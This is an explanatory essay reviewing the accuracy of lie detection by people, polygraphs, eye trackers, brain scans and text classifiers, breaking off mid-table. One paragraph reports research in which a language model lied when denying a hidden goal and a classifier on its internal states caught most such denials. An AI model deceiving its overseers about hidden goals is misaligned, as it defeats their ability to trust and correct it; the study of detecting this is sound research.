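# Automated lie detection with AI: how accurate it is, and its possible use in repression and arms control

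## What does a lie detector measure, and how is its accuracy judged?

Automated lie detection uses software to judge whether a person is lying. The software may work from a transcript, a voice recording, video of the face and hands, eye movements, sweating and heart rate, or a brain scan. The polygraph, which dates from the 1920s, records breathing, heart rate, blood pressure and the skin's electrical response while an examiner asks questions. AI adds a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort new statements into truthful and deceptive. *The emergence of "truth machines"?* (Oravec, 2022) lists FedEx in Panama, Uber in Mexico and dozens of US police departments among the customers of EyeDetect, a 30-minute test that judges truthfulness from eye movements.

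A state with a working lie detector could question its citizens about their loyalty and punish those who lied. It could also use the detector to question another country's engineers about a secret weapons programme. Both uses depend on how accurate the detector is, and nobody can judge that without first deciding what it should detect.

### What counts as deception

Deception is a deliberate attempt to make someone believe something the speaker thinks is false. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same definition. It is the largest review so far of software that looks for lies in text.

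Whether someone is lying depends on what they believe, so checking a statement against the facts can give the wrong answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives two examples. Someone who says that the enemy has weapons of mass destruction, and wrongly believes it, has made an honest mistake. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tries to mislead his interrogators by telling them that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery, and he is lying even though the comrade happens to be there.

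Under the traditional philosophical definition, a lie requires a statement, so keeping silent cannot be a lie. But silence or a true statement is still deception if it is meant to mislead, whereas forgetting to mention something is not. In the encyclopedia's example, a man asks his girlfriend whether she has seen her ex this week. She answers truthfully that the ex has had mononucleosis for two weeks, but leaves out that she had a date with him the night before.

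Researchers have mostly tested automated lie detectors on outright fabrication, which was the subject of 64% of the 289 reports that Loconte and colleagues reviewed. A good score on invented stories is weak evidence of how well a detector would judge the girlfriend's answer.

### Cues stand in for lies

Every lie detector measures cues and infers from them whether a person is lying, because no instrument can directly measure whether people believe what they are saying. Cues are observable features of speech, behaviour or physiology that differ, on average, between liars and truth-tellers. No known cue is unique to lying, and *The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues*, a 2022 review, describes the known cues as faint at best.

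Stress is the oldest cue used in lie detection. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a scientific review of the polygraph as a tool for vetting US government staff, describes the theory that lying causes psychological arousal, which causes bodily arousal, which the machine records and the examiner scores. The early steps are weak because people's bodies respond differently to the same arousal, and because arousal has many causes besides lying. One is the fear of not being believed, so a nervous innocent person can fail the test even when the equipment works perfectly. The review cites evidence that truthful people whom others think guilty, and truthful members of stigmatised groups, may show the responses that examiners expect from liars.

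Because of that problem, many researchers turned to signs of mental effort. A liar has to hold back the truth, invent something plausible, keep the story straight and watch their own behaviour. *Catching a Deceiver in the Act* explains that both liars and truth-tellers are tense in most interviews, but perhaps only liars make this extra effort. But a truthful witness trying to recall a date from years ago is also working hard, and an uncooperative person can fake the signs. The neuroscientist Nancy Kanwisher, in *The Use of fMRI in Lie Detection*, suggests that someone in a brain scanner could probably activate all the regions supposedly linked to lying by repeatedly subtracting seven in their head.

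Another method, the concealed information test, checks whether a person recognises details that only someone involved would know. The test detects a memory, and examiners infer a lie if the person has denied knowing those details. Text classifiers look for differences in language between true and false accounts, such as how many details an account contains or whether it contradicts itself.

Lies told by AI models are a separate problem, because researchers can read a model's internal states directly and have no comparable access to a human mind. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) examined two models that both denied having the same hidden goal, one lying and one honest. A classifier that used their internal states caught 94% of the lying denials and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest ones. It can still be hard to establish whether a model is lying. *Did you lie?* (Cooney,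 Africa and Irving, 2026) points out that a model that learned in training to assert something false may have come to believe it, in which case it is not lying.

### Ground truth

To find out how often a detector is right, researchers have to know independently which statements were lies. This knowledge, called ground truth, is scarce. Only 12% of the reports that Loconte and colleagues reviewed used statements that could be fully verified, such as descriptions of an object or a video that the researchers had in front of them.

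Researchers can get labels by telling people to lie. Kanwisher describes a 2005 brain-scanning experiment in which volunteers "stole" either a ring or a watch, as instructed, and then denied having taken either. The researchers therefore knew which denials were false. Kanwisher objects that a false answer given on instruction "isn't a lie" but an "instructed falsehood". This may be a little too strong, since the volunteers stood to win $50 if an investigator could not tell from the scans when they were lying, which gave them some reason to deceive. But a real suspect may face prison, which is a much higher stake than $50, and is likely to be extremely anxious whether guilty or not.

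Another weakness of many text studies is that researchers ask one group for a true story and another for a false one, then assume without checking that everyone complied. Truth-tellers add invented details and liars borrow from real memories, so a story's label may not fit every sentence in it. Researchers can instead let volunteers decide when to lie, but *Deceptively simple*, a discussion of these laboratory methods, notes that volunteers then lie less often and the experimenter loses control.

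Courtroom testimony has real stakes, which laboratory experiments lack. In *Deception Detection using Real-life Trial Data*, Pérez-Rosas, Abouelenien and colleagues (2015) collected 121 video clips of testimony and labelled 61 deceptive and 60 truthful. They relied heavily on trial outcomes to label the clips. They counted denials by defendants who were found guilty, and testimony in favour of guilty defendants, as deceptive. They counted statements by people who were later exonerated, and testimony that police had verified, as truthful.

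If a jury convicts the wrong person, this method records a truthful denial as a lie. It also records a lie when a friend testifies in good faith for a guilty defendant but is mistaken. Jurors watch faces too, so a classifier trained on verdicts may partly learn who looks guilty to a jury. The system agreed with the labels 60–75% of the time, but its accuracy at detecting lies depends on how accurate those labels were.

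Confessions cannot settle whether a lie detector was right, because the test itself can produce false ones. The National Research Council reports a study in which experimenters showed people a fake polygraph reading of a strong response to a question about a minor theft they had not committed, and 17% then confessed to it. Anyone who used those confessions to check the polygraph's accuracy would have counted its errors as successes.

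### What an accuracy figure leaves out

Even with perfect ground truth, "75% accurate" is an incomplete description, because a detector can make two kinds of error. It can miss a lie or flag a truthful person (a false positive). Sensitivity is the share of lies that the detector flags, and specificity is the share of truthful statements that it passes as truthful. The table shows three imaginary detectors, each tested on 100 lies and 100 truthful statements.

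| Detector | Sensitivity | Specificity | False positives | Correct overall | Share of flagged statements that are lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 75% | 25 | 75% | 75% |
| B | 55% | 95% | 5 | 75% | 92% |
| C | 95% | 55% | 45 | 75% | 68% |

Detector C catches nearly every liar but accuses almost half of the honest people, whereas Detector B accuses few honest people but misses nearly half of the liars. Investigators looking for leads might accept C's errors, but a court should not. The two error rates also differ in real results. In another brain-scanning experiment that Kanwisher describes, the method was right on 76% of individual answers, but it missed 31% of the lies and flagged 16% of the truths as lies.

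The last column is the predictive value: the share of flagged people, or here statements, that are in fact deceptive. It is the number that matters most to someone whom the machine has just flagged, and it depends on the base rate, the share of liars among those tested:

predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

In the table, half of the statements are lies. If only one in ten were a lie, detector A's predictive value would drop from 75% to 25%, even though the detector itself was the same. Overall accuracy would also change, to 91% for B and 59% for C. A program that labelled every statement truthful would be correct 90% of the time but would detect no lies.

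Examiners can also raise their percentage correct by calling difficult cases inconclusive and leaving them out of the count. The National Research Council found that the share of such "no opinion" results ranged from 0% to 50% across nine datasets from the US Department of Defense's polygraph institute.

Detectors usually produce a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which a score counts as a lie. The council calls this a policy choice and illustrates it with one hypothetical test at three thresholds. With a high threshold, the test flags 50% of liars and 12% of truthful people. With a low one, it flags 88% of liars and 50% of truthful people. With one in between, it judges 72.5% of each group correctly. The test is equally good at telling the groups apart at all three thresholds, which differ only in the tolerance for each kind of error.

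A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots a test's sensitivity against its false positive rate at every possible threshold. It comes from signal detection theory, which engineers developed for radar and sonar. The area under the curve summarizes the test's performance across all thresholds. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen liar scores higher than a randomly chosen truth-teller. Guessing gives an area of 0.5, and a perfect test gives 1.0.

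The council's hypothetical test has an area of 0.8, which means it would pick out the liar from a pair of one liar and one truth-teller 80% of the time. Judging one person alone is harder, so the same test is right only 72.5% of the time at its balanced setting. A test with an area of 0.9 would be right about 82% of the time at that setting.

The ring-and-watch experiment reported 90% success, but the researchers knew that each volunteer was lying about exactly one of the two objects and only had to work out which. An interrogator seldom knows that much in advance. The area under the curve includes thresholds that nobody would use in practice, so a buyer still needs the two error rates at the threshold in actual use.

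### A known event or a general search

When police ask a suspect "Did you see the victim on Monday?", they are asking about a known event, and the question has a definite answer. Other evidence has usually already pointed to the suspect, so the base rate of guilt may be fairly high. Screening means testing many people when no particular act is known to have happened. A typical screening question is more like "Did you ever reveal classified information to an unauthorized person?", and the person answering may not know the true answer. One employee might remember carrying a badly wrapped report outside a secure area for a minute and react to the question, while another who did the same doesn't think of it.

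Examiners may also be unclear about what the test is meant to detect. When the US Department of Energy began screening staff for espionage and sabotage, 85 of the first 2,000 people tested showed what examiners call a significant response. All 85 were cleared after admitting to minor infractions such as "pillow talk". Officials told the National Research Council that the programme was looking for serious breaches. By that standard, all 85 were false positives, assuming none was hiding something worse. The examiners seemed to regard the admissions as successes. If so, they should also have counted a miss for every employee who had committed a similar infraction and passed. The council heard repeatedly that almost everyone with a security clearance has committed at least one such infraction.

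Liars are also usually rare among the people screened (a low base rate), so even a good test flags more honest people than liars. A more lenient threshold flags fewer honest people but misses more liars. Accuracy figures therefore do not carry over between screening and investigations of specific incidents. The National Research Council estimated the polygraph's accuracy from 57 studies, all of specific incidents and mostly of mock crimes, and concluded that accuracy in screening was almost certainly lower.

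## How well do people detect lies?

People who judge whether a stranger is lying, without training or an aid such as a polygraph, are right about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This figure comes from *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006), which pooled 206 reports covering 24,483 judges. In a typical study, about 41 judges each watched 16 strangers speak for a little under a minute, and half of the statements were lies.

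The judges correctly classified 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies. An accusation from such a judge is very weak evidence of a lie. If one statement in ten is a lie, only about 12% of the statements they flag will be lies, compared with 10% of statements picked at random.

Across 292 groups of judges, the best group averaged 73% accuracy and the worst 31%, but the extreme scores came from small studies. In one study with more than 10,000 judgments, accuracy was 54.3%. Bond and DePaulo conclude that the occasional result near 70% is most plausibly due to luck.

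Seeing the speaker helped very little. Judges who watched video without sound were right 50.5% of the time, those who only listened 53%, and those who had both 54%. Silent video also made anxious people look dishonest. Judges believed 54% of speakers who had no special reason to care about being believed, but only 47% of those who did. Having such a reason made speakers look deceptive whether or not they were lying.

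Bond and DePaulo report that studies of high-stakes lies, and of lies between people who know each other well, have also found accuracy rates within a few points of 50%. They cite these studies in reply to critics who object that laboratory lies are often trivial.

### Why watching people doesn't work

*Why Do Lie Catchers Fail* (Hartwig, 2011) describes two common explanations for these results. People may look for the wrong cues, or there may be few good cues to find.

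People hold false beliefs about lying. A worldwide stereotype is that liars fidget and avoid eye contact. *Strong, but Wrong* found that police officers and lay people both held many incorrect beliefs about nonverbal cues, although their beliefs about verbal cues were closer to the research findings.

But good cues are also scarce. *Cues to Deception*, a 2003 meta-analysis by DePaulo and colleagues, covered 158 cues. Most had no link to lying, and the rest were generally only weakly related to it.

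Researchers usually express the strength of a cue as an effect size, *d*, which is the difference between the averages for liars and truth-tellers divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread within each group). If both groups follow bell curves of the same width and are equally common, the most accurate rule puts the threshold halfway between the two averages. Its accuracy is Φ(*d*/2), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution. A cue with a *d* of 0.2 gives 54% accuracy, 0.5 gives 60%, and 1.0 gives 69%. Reaching 90% would take a *d* of about 2.6.

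This limits machines as well as people. A camera can count blinks better than a detective can, but the count is useless if liars and truth-tellers blink about equally often. A machine could still do better by combining many weak cues, or by finding cues nobody has thought to measure. Loconte and colleagues cite a meta-analysis suggesting that an effective combination of known cues could in theory reach about 68% accuracy. Very roughly, people lose 14 percentage points by using the cues badly, and the rest of their errors occur because the cues are weak.

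The cues may be even weaker than the 2003 analysis suggested, because journals tend to publish striking results and small studies tend to produce them. *Lessons From Pinocchio* (Luke, 2019) used simulations to examine how much this could inflate the published effects. According to *The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues*, slight publication bias would be enough to produce the same published evidence even if none of these cues helped people spot a lie. Luke also found that the more often researchers had studied a cue, the less evidence there was that it worked.

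### Professionals and supposed experts

Police officers, judges and other professionals do no better than students. Bond and DePaulo found no significant difference in accuracy across 19 studies in which professionals and non-professionals judged the same statements. Across the wider literature, professionals were somewhat more suspicious, judging 52% of statements truthful, compared with 56% for everyone else. *Who Can Best Catch a Liar?* (Aamodt and Custer, 2006) pooled 108 studies with 16,537 participants and also found no professional advantage. Neither experience nor confidence was related to accuracy.

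Experience may not help, partly because the job gives misleading feedback. In an interview for *The simple questions that can expose any liar, according to psychologists* (Day, 2026), the psychologist Sharon Leal imagines one customs officer who searches people who touch their ears and another who searches people who look them straight in the eye. Both will sometimes find contraband and take it as proof that their method works, but neither will learn about the smugglers they waved through.

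A high score on one test doesn't show that someone is exceptionally good at detecting lies, because luck alone will produce some high scores. If 41 people guess on 16 statements each, one or two of them should get at least 75% right. *Lie defectives*, in Science News, reports that Bond and DePaulo later analyzed individual scores and found that the best rate was about 75%, no higher than guessing would have produced. Most people scored near 54%. Some people may still have the talent, but anyone who claims it should have to repeat their score on new speakers.

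### Why people believe liars

The communication researcher Timothy Levine uses truth-default theory to explain why people readily believe lies. According to the theory, people passively accept what others tell them unless something makes them suspicious, and disbelief takes deliberate thought. In *Five Reasons Why I Am Skeptical That Indirect or Unconscious Lie Detection Is Superior to Direct Deception Detection*, Levine argues that this default makes efficient communication and cooperation possible.

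The default works because most statements are honest. Suppose 95 out of 100 statements are honest. Someone who believes everything will be right 95% of the time. Someone who judges each statement as well as Bond and DePaulo's participants did will be right about 60% of the time, and will wrongly accuse 37 honest speakers. However, the person who believes everything will miss all five lies, which might be fine among friends but is a serious problem for a fraud investigator.

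Once people are suspicious, their accuracy depends more on what they know than on how carefully they watch. Levine (2021), in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*, predicts that careful thought improves accuracy when the content of a statement is informative. Social Science Space's *Putting the detective work in lie detection* (2015) describes a 2001 study in which students' accuracy rose from near chance to 69% when the interviews concerned issues on their own campus. It also describes a 2002 experiment in which Levine and colleagues asked people to recall a lie they had caught. Most had caught it through evidence or a confession. Laboratory studies usually remove such information, so the 54% figure measures how well people judge speech and behaviour on the spot and provides little evidence of how often lies eventually come out.

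The main objection to Levine's theory is that belief may be an educated guess rather than a default. *Response* (Stel and van Dijk, 2021) describes this rival account, psychologist Chris Street's adaptive lie detector theory. Street argues that people use reliable cues when they have them and otherwise rely on their knowledge that most communication is honest. People who expect lies should therefore guess "lie" more often. Professionals' greater suspicion fits that prediction, but it also fits Levine's theory, since police work often triggers suspicion. Laboratory studies can't easily settle the matter, because asking someone "Is this a lie?" already makes them consider the possibility.

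The two theories agree on more than this dispute suggests. Street warns in Technology Networks' *The lying game* that training interrogators to trust their gut feelings would be "a very bad way to go", and Levine is also sceptical of unconscious lie detection. General distrust makes people believe fewer statements, but it doesn't make them better at detecting lies. *Distrusting minds, skeptical judgments?*, a 2025 paper, cites a large replication in which more trusting people believed more statements but were no worse at telling lies from truths.

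### Making lying harder

If natural cues are faint, an interviewer can try to create stronger ones. *Outsmarting the Liars* proposes asking questions that demand more mental effort from liars than from truth-tellers. For example, the interviewer asks a suspect to describe the evening in order, then backwards. This should be harder for a liar, who has to reverse an invented story without contradicting the first version, than for a truthful person, who can rely on memory. The extra effort should produce more mistakes and hesitations, which the interviewer can look for. *Increasing Cognitive Load to Facilitate Lie Detection* (2007) tested this reverse-order method.

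Interviewers can also ask questions that a liar is unlikely to have prepared for, such as how the furniture in a restaurant was arranged. Or they can ask for the whole story several times and encourage the person to say more. Truth-tellers tend to add details with each telling, whereas liars keep their stories simple because they have to remember and defend every detail they invent.

Vrij, Fisher and Blank (2017) pooled studies of all three techniques, known together as the cognitive approach. In 14 direct comparisons with standard interviews, they found these accuracy rates:

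| | Cognitive approach | Standard interview |
|---|---|---|
| Truths | 67% | 57% |
| Lies | 67% | 47% |
| Overall | 71% | 56% |

(The overall figure for the cognitive approach is higher than both of its parts, so it can't be a simple average of them.)

Other researchers dispute the gain of 15 percentage points. *A critical look at meta-analytic evidence for the cognitive approach to lie detection* (Levine, Blair and Carpenter, 2018) reanalysed the same data and found a much smaller advantage. Levine and colleagues argued that the original analysis had mixed different kinds of measurement, relied on unusual control groups and used unreliable data. Vrij and colleagues rejected all three criticisms in *A re-analysis that supports our main results*, but described the improvement as "modest" and said that their critics had reached the same conclusion.

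*Does the cognitive approach to lie detection improve the accuracy of human observers?* (Mac Giolla and Luke, 2020) looked only at human observers. Their average accuracy was 60%, falling to 55% after a correction for publication bias, and the uncertainty range around the corrected figure included chance. Observers who didn't know which cues to look for scored 52%, compared with 76% for those the researchers had told. The cognitive approach's questions therefore seem to give almost no help to observers who don't know how to interpret the answers.

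The 76% figure may be too high for real interviews. *The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues* notes that people who judge a series of statements gradually learn what counts as short or detailed in that set. A police officer usually has only one suspect's account, with nothing to compare it to. The review suggests counting only each participant's first judgment. Mac Giolla and Luke add that there is little research on countermeasures, such as a suspect rehearsing the story backwards.

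Another problem with many published accuracy figures is that researchers measure some feature of a set of statements, find the threshold that best separates lies from truths, and then report how well that threshold works on the same statements. The threshold partly fits accidents of the sample, especially a small one. *Being accurate about accuracy in verbal deception detection* (Kleinberg, Arntz and Verschuere, 2019) found that 81% of recent studies that reported accuracy had used this procedure, and showed by simulation that it can make a useless test look valid. Researchers can avoid the problem by cross-validation, which sets the threshold on some of the statements and tests it on the others.

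The correction makes a large difference to criterion-based content analysis, a method that courts in many countries accept as evidence. An assessor checks a statement for features thought to indicate a real memory, such as unexpected complications or admitted gaps. Studies usually put its accuracy at around 70%, but *The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues* estimates that it is 58% after correcting for this inflation. Even on a generous estimate of the method's strength, a threshold that catches 95% of lies would also flag 75% of true statements, and one that wrongly flags only 1% of true statements would catch fewer than 9% of lies.

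The most striking result comes from a related method that combines demanding interviews with scoring of the answers. After eight hours of training, a group of experienced US police officers improved their accuracy at detecting lies from barely above chance to about 90%. But one laboratory has produced much of the evidence for this method, and the officers judged recorded statements, so it isn't clear they would do as well in live interviews.

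### Asking for details that someone can check

Another approach is to ask for details that can be verified and count how many the person gives. This puts liars in a dilemma, because specific details make a story more convincing but an investigator might check them. For example, a suspect's claim that she was on the number 25 bus would count, because the police can investigate it, but a claim that she was alone in her kitchen would not.

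Across 28 comparisons, truth-tellers gave more checkable details than liars did, while the two groups gave similar numbers of uncheckable ones. The effect size was 0.49, which corresponds to about 60% accuracy. Most of the studies were small, and the method's inventors co-authored many of those with the largest effects. There is also no obvious number of checkable details below which an interviewer should conclude that someone is lying. For example, an innocent person who was alone in her kitchen may have none to offer.

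But an interviewer who checks the details doesn't need to rely on how many there are. If the bus camera shows an empty seat, that is much better evidence than anything about how the suspect told the story.

### Withholding the evidence

In the strategic use of evidence, the interviewer at first withholds something they already know. Suppose police have footage of a suspect entering an office on the night of a theft. If they show it at once, a guilty suspect can invent an innocent reason for being there. So they first ask the suspect to describe the evening in their own words, without mentioning the footage. An innocent person will probably mention the visit, while a guilty one may leave it out or deny it. The police then ask more specific questions and reveal the evidence late and gradually. A guilty suspect has by then committed to a story and must either contradict the footage or change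 the account.

In experiments with staged crimes, guilty participants contradicted the evidence much more often when interviewers disclosed it late and gradually. *The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues* describes this as by far the most promising method for human interviewers. Interviewers don't have to rely on faint cues, because the method produces a specific contradiction that a court or another investigator can examine.

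A contradiction still doesn't prove a lie, because innocent participants sometimes contradicted the evidence too. The review recommends treating a contradiction as a reason to investigate further. The method also requires reliable evidence before the interview and a skilled interviewer for each suspect, so it is of little use for screening airport passengers, about whom the authorities have no evidence to withhold.

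## What can polygraphs, eye trackers and brain scans detect?

Instruments can record reactions that people barely notice in themselves, such as slightly sweatier fingertips or a wider pupil. Examiners then have to work out what caused the reaction.

### How a polygraph examination works

A polygraph takes several measurements at once. Belts around the chest and abdomen track breathing. Electrodes on two fingers pass a tiny current through the skin, which conducts better as the sweat glands become active. A cuff on the arm tracks the pulse and changes in blood pressure. Some machines also shine light into a fingertip to measure blood flow and use a seat pad to detect movement.

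People's bodies differ, so examiners compare each person's reactions to different questions. The most common format is the comparison question test. In an example from *Broadening the Use of the Concealed Information Test in the Field*, the relevant question is about the crime ("Did you rob the Mart last night?") and the comparison question is about a vaguer, lesser wrong ("Did you ever take something that did not belong to you?"). Almost everyone has done that, so a person who answers "no" is probably lying or at least unsure. The examiner also asks neutral questions to see how the person reacts when nothing is at stake.

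Examiners expect a robber to react more strongly to the relevant question, about the robbery, and an innocent person to the comparison question. *Development of a Deep-Learning-Based Computerized Scoring Algorithm* (Heo and Hwang, 2025) describes a typical test as 10–12 yes-or-no questions over about five minutes, all of which the examiner has reviewed with the person beforehand. Under one common scoring system, the examiner gives a positive score when the comparison question produces the larger reaction and a negative score when the relevant question does. A clearly positive total counts as truthful, a clearly negative one as deceptive, and one near zero as inconclusive.

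The test relies on the doubtful assumption that innocent people will worry more about the comparison question. Someone facing a robbery charge may well worry more about the question that could send them to prison than about a pen they once took from an office. The National Research Council considered whether high stakes might make the test more accurate, by strengthening liars' reactions to the relevant questions, or less accurate, by making frightened innocent people react as liars do. It could not settle this because only one of the laboratory studies it reviewed had stakes that affected people's lives outside the laboratory, and that study was too small to be useful.

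### Testing for recognition

The concealed information test avoids this assumption. Suppose a thief stole a gold ring. The examiner shows a suspect pictures of earrings, a necklace, the ring, a brooch and a bracelet, and records the reaction to each. People react involuntarily to things they find meaningful, a reaction psychologists call the orienting response. The ring should stand out to the thief, but an innocent person has no reason to react to it more than to the brooch. Nervousness matters less, because a nervous innocent person should be about equally nervous at all five pictures.

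Researchers can also calculate how often the test should accuse innocent people. In *Evaluating eye-tracking as a method for deception detection against the polygraph* (2026), Celniak, Słapczyńska and colleagues staged a theft of exam questions and gave each participant a polygraph test about four details of it. A detail earned two points if it produced the largest skin response among five items, and one point for the second largest. Five or more points out of eight counted as recognition. An innocent person whose responses were random would score that high about 10% of the time. In the experiment, the test flagged 2 of 17 innocent people, or 12%. Asking about more details would lower the expected rate. The same calculation is impossible for the comparison question test, because nobody knows how strongly a particular innocent person will react to an accusation.

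Participants in this experiment only had to repeat the names of the items aloud. The guilty ones never lied during the test, but it still flagged 15 of the 17 whose charts the examiner could score.

*Current Research and Potential Applications of the Concealed Information Test* describes a meta-analysis of 80 laboratory studies with 5,198 participants. The average effect size for skin responses was 1.55, and 2.1 in studies with a mock crime. If we again assume bell curves, these effect sizes correspond to about 78% and 85% accuracy. Both effect sizes are far larger than those for cues that human observers can see.

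Suitable details are hard to find. The culprit must have noticed and remembered them, and innocent suspects must not have learned them from the police or the news. Guidelines call for at least four such details if this is the only test. *A comprehensive meta-analysis of the comparison question polygraph test* (Honts, Thurber and Handler, 2021) argues that real cases rarely provide them, and that the test missed many guilty people in the existing field studies. Japan is the only country whose police use the test widely. Honts and colleagues estimate that even there police use it for only about 0.6% of crimes, based on about 5,000 tests a year and 817,338 criminal acts in 2018.

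This problem usually makes the method unusable for screening. For example, an examiner who doesn't know whether anyone has leaked a document can't show employees a picture of the leaked one.

### How accurate the polygraph is

The National Research Council judged most of the relevant polygraph studies to be below the standard that US science agencies usually require for funding, but their average results were fairly consistent. Across 52 sets of laboratory data, the median area under the curve was 0.86, which corresponds to about 78% accuracy when the test misjudges liars and truth-tellers at the same rate. Seven sets of field data from real police cases had a median of 0.89. The council concluded that the polygraph can tell lies from truth about a specific incident at rates "well above chance, though well below perfection", at least among people who aren't trained to beat it.

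Results varied widely around those averages. Among studies that flagged about 10% of truthful people, the share of liars caught ranged from 43% to 100%. Random variation in small samples explains only part of that range, and the council had little success finding other explanations. Concealed information tests did slightly better than comparison question tests (0.88 against 0.85), but the difference was not statistically significant. Newer studies did not produce better results than older ones.

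The council thought even these averages were probably too high for real investigations. Laboratories test people right after a clear-cut event, with skilled examiners and well-maintained machines. In the field, examiners usually know something about the evidence beforehand, so their expectations can influence how they conduct the test. Medical tests also tend to perform worse in ordinary clinics than in the studies that first evaluated them.

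The council concluded that the polygraph is not accurate enough for US federal agencies to rely on for screening. If an agency set the threshold low enough to catch most spies, it would implicate at least hundreds of innocent employees for each spy. The council accepted that screening might deter some wrongdoing and prompt admissions, but these benefits depend on employees believing that the test works.

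Honts and colleagues reach a more favourable conclusion. They pooled 138 datasets, 43% of which were too recent for the council's review, and calculated an area under the curve of 0.91. They also estimated that the comparison question test catches 88% of liars and passes 84% of truthful people, although they warn that these two figures combine studies with different scoring rules.

Honts and colleagues also report that accuracy rose with motivation and was highest when the test had real consequences. That would answer the objection that laboratory tests are too artificial. But when they analysed the experiments alone, motivation made no significant difference. The apparent gain came from the field studies, where researchers have the most trouble establishing who was lying. The same conversion that gives 0.91 for all the studies gives about 0.88 for the experiments alone, close to the council's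 0.86.

In *Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique* (2019), Iacono and Ben-Shakhar argue that the quality of the research has hardly changed and that the council's conclusions still stand. They use a thought experiment to explain how a polygraph that works no better than a coin toss could look accurate in a field study. Examiners interrogate the people who fail, and some of the guilty ones confess, which confirms the result. Guilty people who pass go home, and nobody discovers the mistake. A researcher who studies only the cases with confessions will find that the test was nearly always right.

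Honts and colleagues reply that a thought experiment isn't evidence. They are right that it doesn't show the polygraph is worthless, since experiments in which the researchers know who is lying also find accuracy well above chance. But it weakens the case for trusting the higher field figures. One of the three, Mark Handler, works for Converus, which sells lie detectors.

The newer research gives little reason to change the conclusion about screening, because Honts and colleagues left out broad pre-employment tests. *Testing the Limits of Evidence Based Polygraph Practices* (Nelson, 2016), an article in a polygraph trade journal, gives an average accuracy of 85% for screening tests that cover several issues (confidence interval 77–93%) and 89% for tests about a known event.

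Heo and Hwang used machine learning to score the charts. They recruited 92 volunteers, some of whom secretly took a ring from an office drawer, and trained a neural network on their breathing, blood pressure, skin conductance and fingertip blood flow. They compared it with two older scoring programs on 78 sets of charts:

| Scoring program | Correct | Wrong | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyScore | 32 | 11 | 35 |
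| OSS-3 | 52 | 25 | 1 |
| Heo and Hwang's network | 77 | 0 | 1 |

The network's result is probably much too high. Each set of charts contained nine groups of questions, and the researchers seem to have divided these groups at random between training and testing. If so, the training data usually included other responses from the person being tested, with the correct labels. The network could then score well by learning each volunteer's pulse and breathing patterns, which would not help with a new suspect. A fairer test would use only people whose data was not used in training.

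### Sensing from a distance

A polygraph needs a cooperative, seated person. In 2008 the US Department of Defense asked JASON, a panel of independent scientists, whether remote sensors could help soldiers recognise hidden enemies and their intentions. The panel's report, *Quest for Truth* (Keller-McNulty, Breaker and colleagues, 2008), found no compelling evidence for monitoring people's bodies remotely in real operations, and no scientific evidence that anyone could detect intent.

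Some sensors had not even been shown to measure the body correctly. One system estimated heart rate by bouncing a laser off the neck and tracking the skin's movement. Its developers tested it on people who lay still with reflective strips on their skin. They also used an ordinary heart monitor to locate each heartbeat in the laser signal, even though the monitor was supposed to be the independent check.

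Thermal cameras can detect warming around the eyes, which some researchers take as a sign of stress. One study reported 87% accuracy in detecting deception among 39 people. The JASON panel noticed that the original measurements gave only 56%. The researchers got the higher figure after smoothing the data, which changed the verdict on 14 people, 13 of them to the correct one. They did not explain why the smoothing was necessary. If they chose it after seeing the results, the 87% is meaningless.

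Voice stress analysis did worse. Its sellers claim that stress changes tiny vibrations in the voice. Researchers tested two commercial systems on 319 people in jail by asking about recent drug use and checking the answers with drug tests, an unusually reliable way to tell who had lied. One system caught 20% of the liars and wrongly flagged 5 truthful people for every liar it caught. The other caught 8% and wrongly flagged 14 truthful people for every liar it caught. *Quest for Truth* (Aftergood, 2021), a post named after the report, quotes the panel's remark that a cardboard box covered in aluminium foil would be a far cheaper way to make people believe they were facing a lie detector.

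The US Department of Homeland Security was then planning a portable checkpoint that would combine seven kinds of measurement, including heart rate, eye movements, facial temperature and voice. The panel liked the idea of adding proven sensors one by one, but found little or no evidence that any of the seven could predict an intention to do harm. Remote sensors have improved since 2008, but even a perfect measurement of someone's heart rate doesn't show why it is high.

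### Eye tracking

EyeDetect is the best-known commercial eye tracker for lie detection. FedEx in Panama and various US police departments have bought it. Its maker, Converus, relies on the theory that lying takes extra mental effort, which shows in the eyes. An infrared camera takes 60 images a second while the person answers true-or-false questions on a tablet. Software then combines measurements such as pupil size and reaction time into a score.

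Converus claims that EyeDetect is 86% accurate. But Wired's *An eye for a lie*, a 2018 investigation, found that the company's own scientists, or students in their laboratories, had carried out all the peer-reviewed studies. In 2013 the US National Security Agency tried an early version on employees, some of whom had taken a mobile phone into a secure area. The test caught only 50% of the guilty employees and cleared just over 80% of the innocent ones. John Kircher, one of EyeDetect's inventors, objected that the reward for passing, an hour off work, was too small. He may be right, but critics make the same complaint about laboratory studies that favour lie detectors.

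Another trial, in Colombia, remains unpublished. According to Kircher, the test seemed to work on well-educated people applying to an airline but not on less educated applicants to security companies, perhaps because some had trouble reading the questions. Converus says it now takes reading ability into account.

The score also depends on the assumed share of guilty people among those tested. Wired obtained emails in which a police sergeant in Georgia doubted an applicant who had scored 61, when 50 was a pass. A company executive replied that the score was based on an assumption that 20–25% of applicants were guilty, and that the applicant would probably have failed under a higher one. Adjusting for the base rate is statistically sound if the rate is known. Otherwise, an examiner's suspicions about a group can turn a pass into a fail on the same camera recording.

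Courts have been cautious about admitting EyeDetect results. KSL's *Can a test detect those lyin' eyes?* reports that only one US jury has considered one, in New Mexico in 2018. A Utah judge later excluded another, even though an expert witness had put the test's accuracy at about 85%.

Researchers can also use eye trackers for a concealed information test. Celniak and colleagues gave all 39 participants both this kind of test and the polygraph. Participants saw four pictures at a time, one showing a detail of the theft, while a camera recorded where they looked, for how long, and how wide their pupils were. The researchers trained three kinds of classifier on the results, leaving each person's data out of training when testing on that person. This avoids the main problem with Heo and Hwang's design.

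| Method | Guilty people flagged | Innocent people passed | Correct overall |
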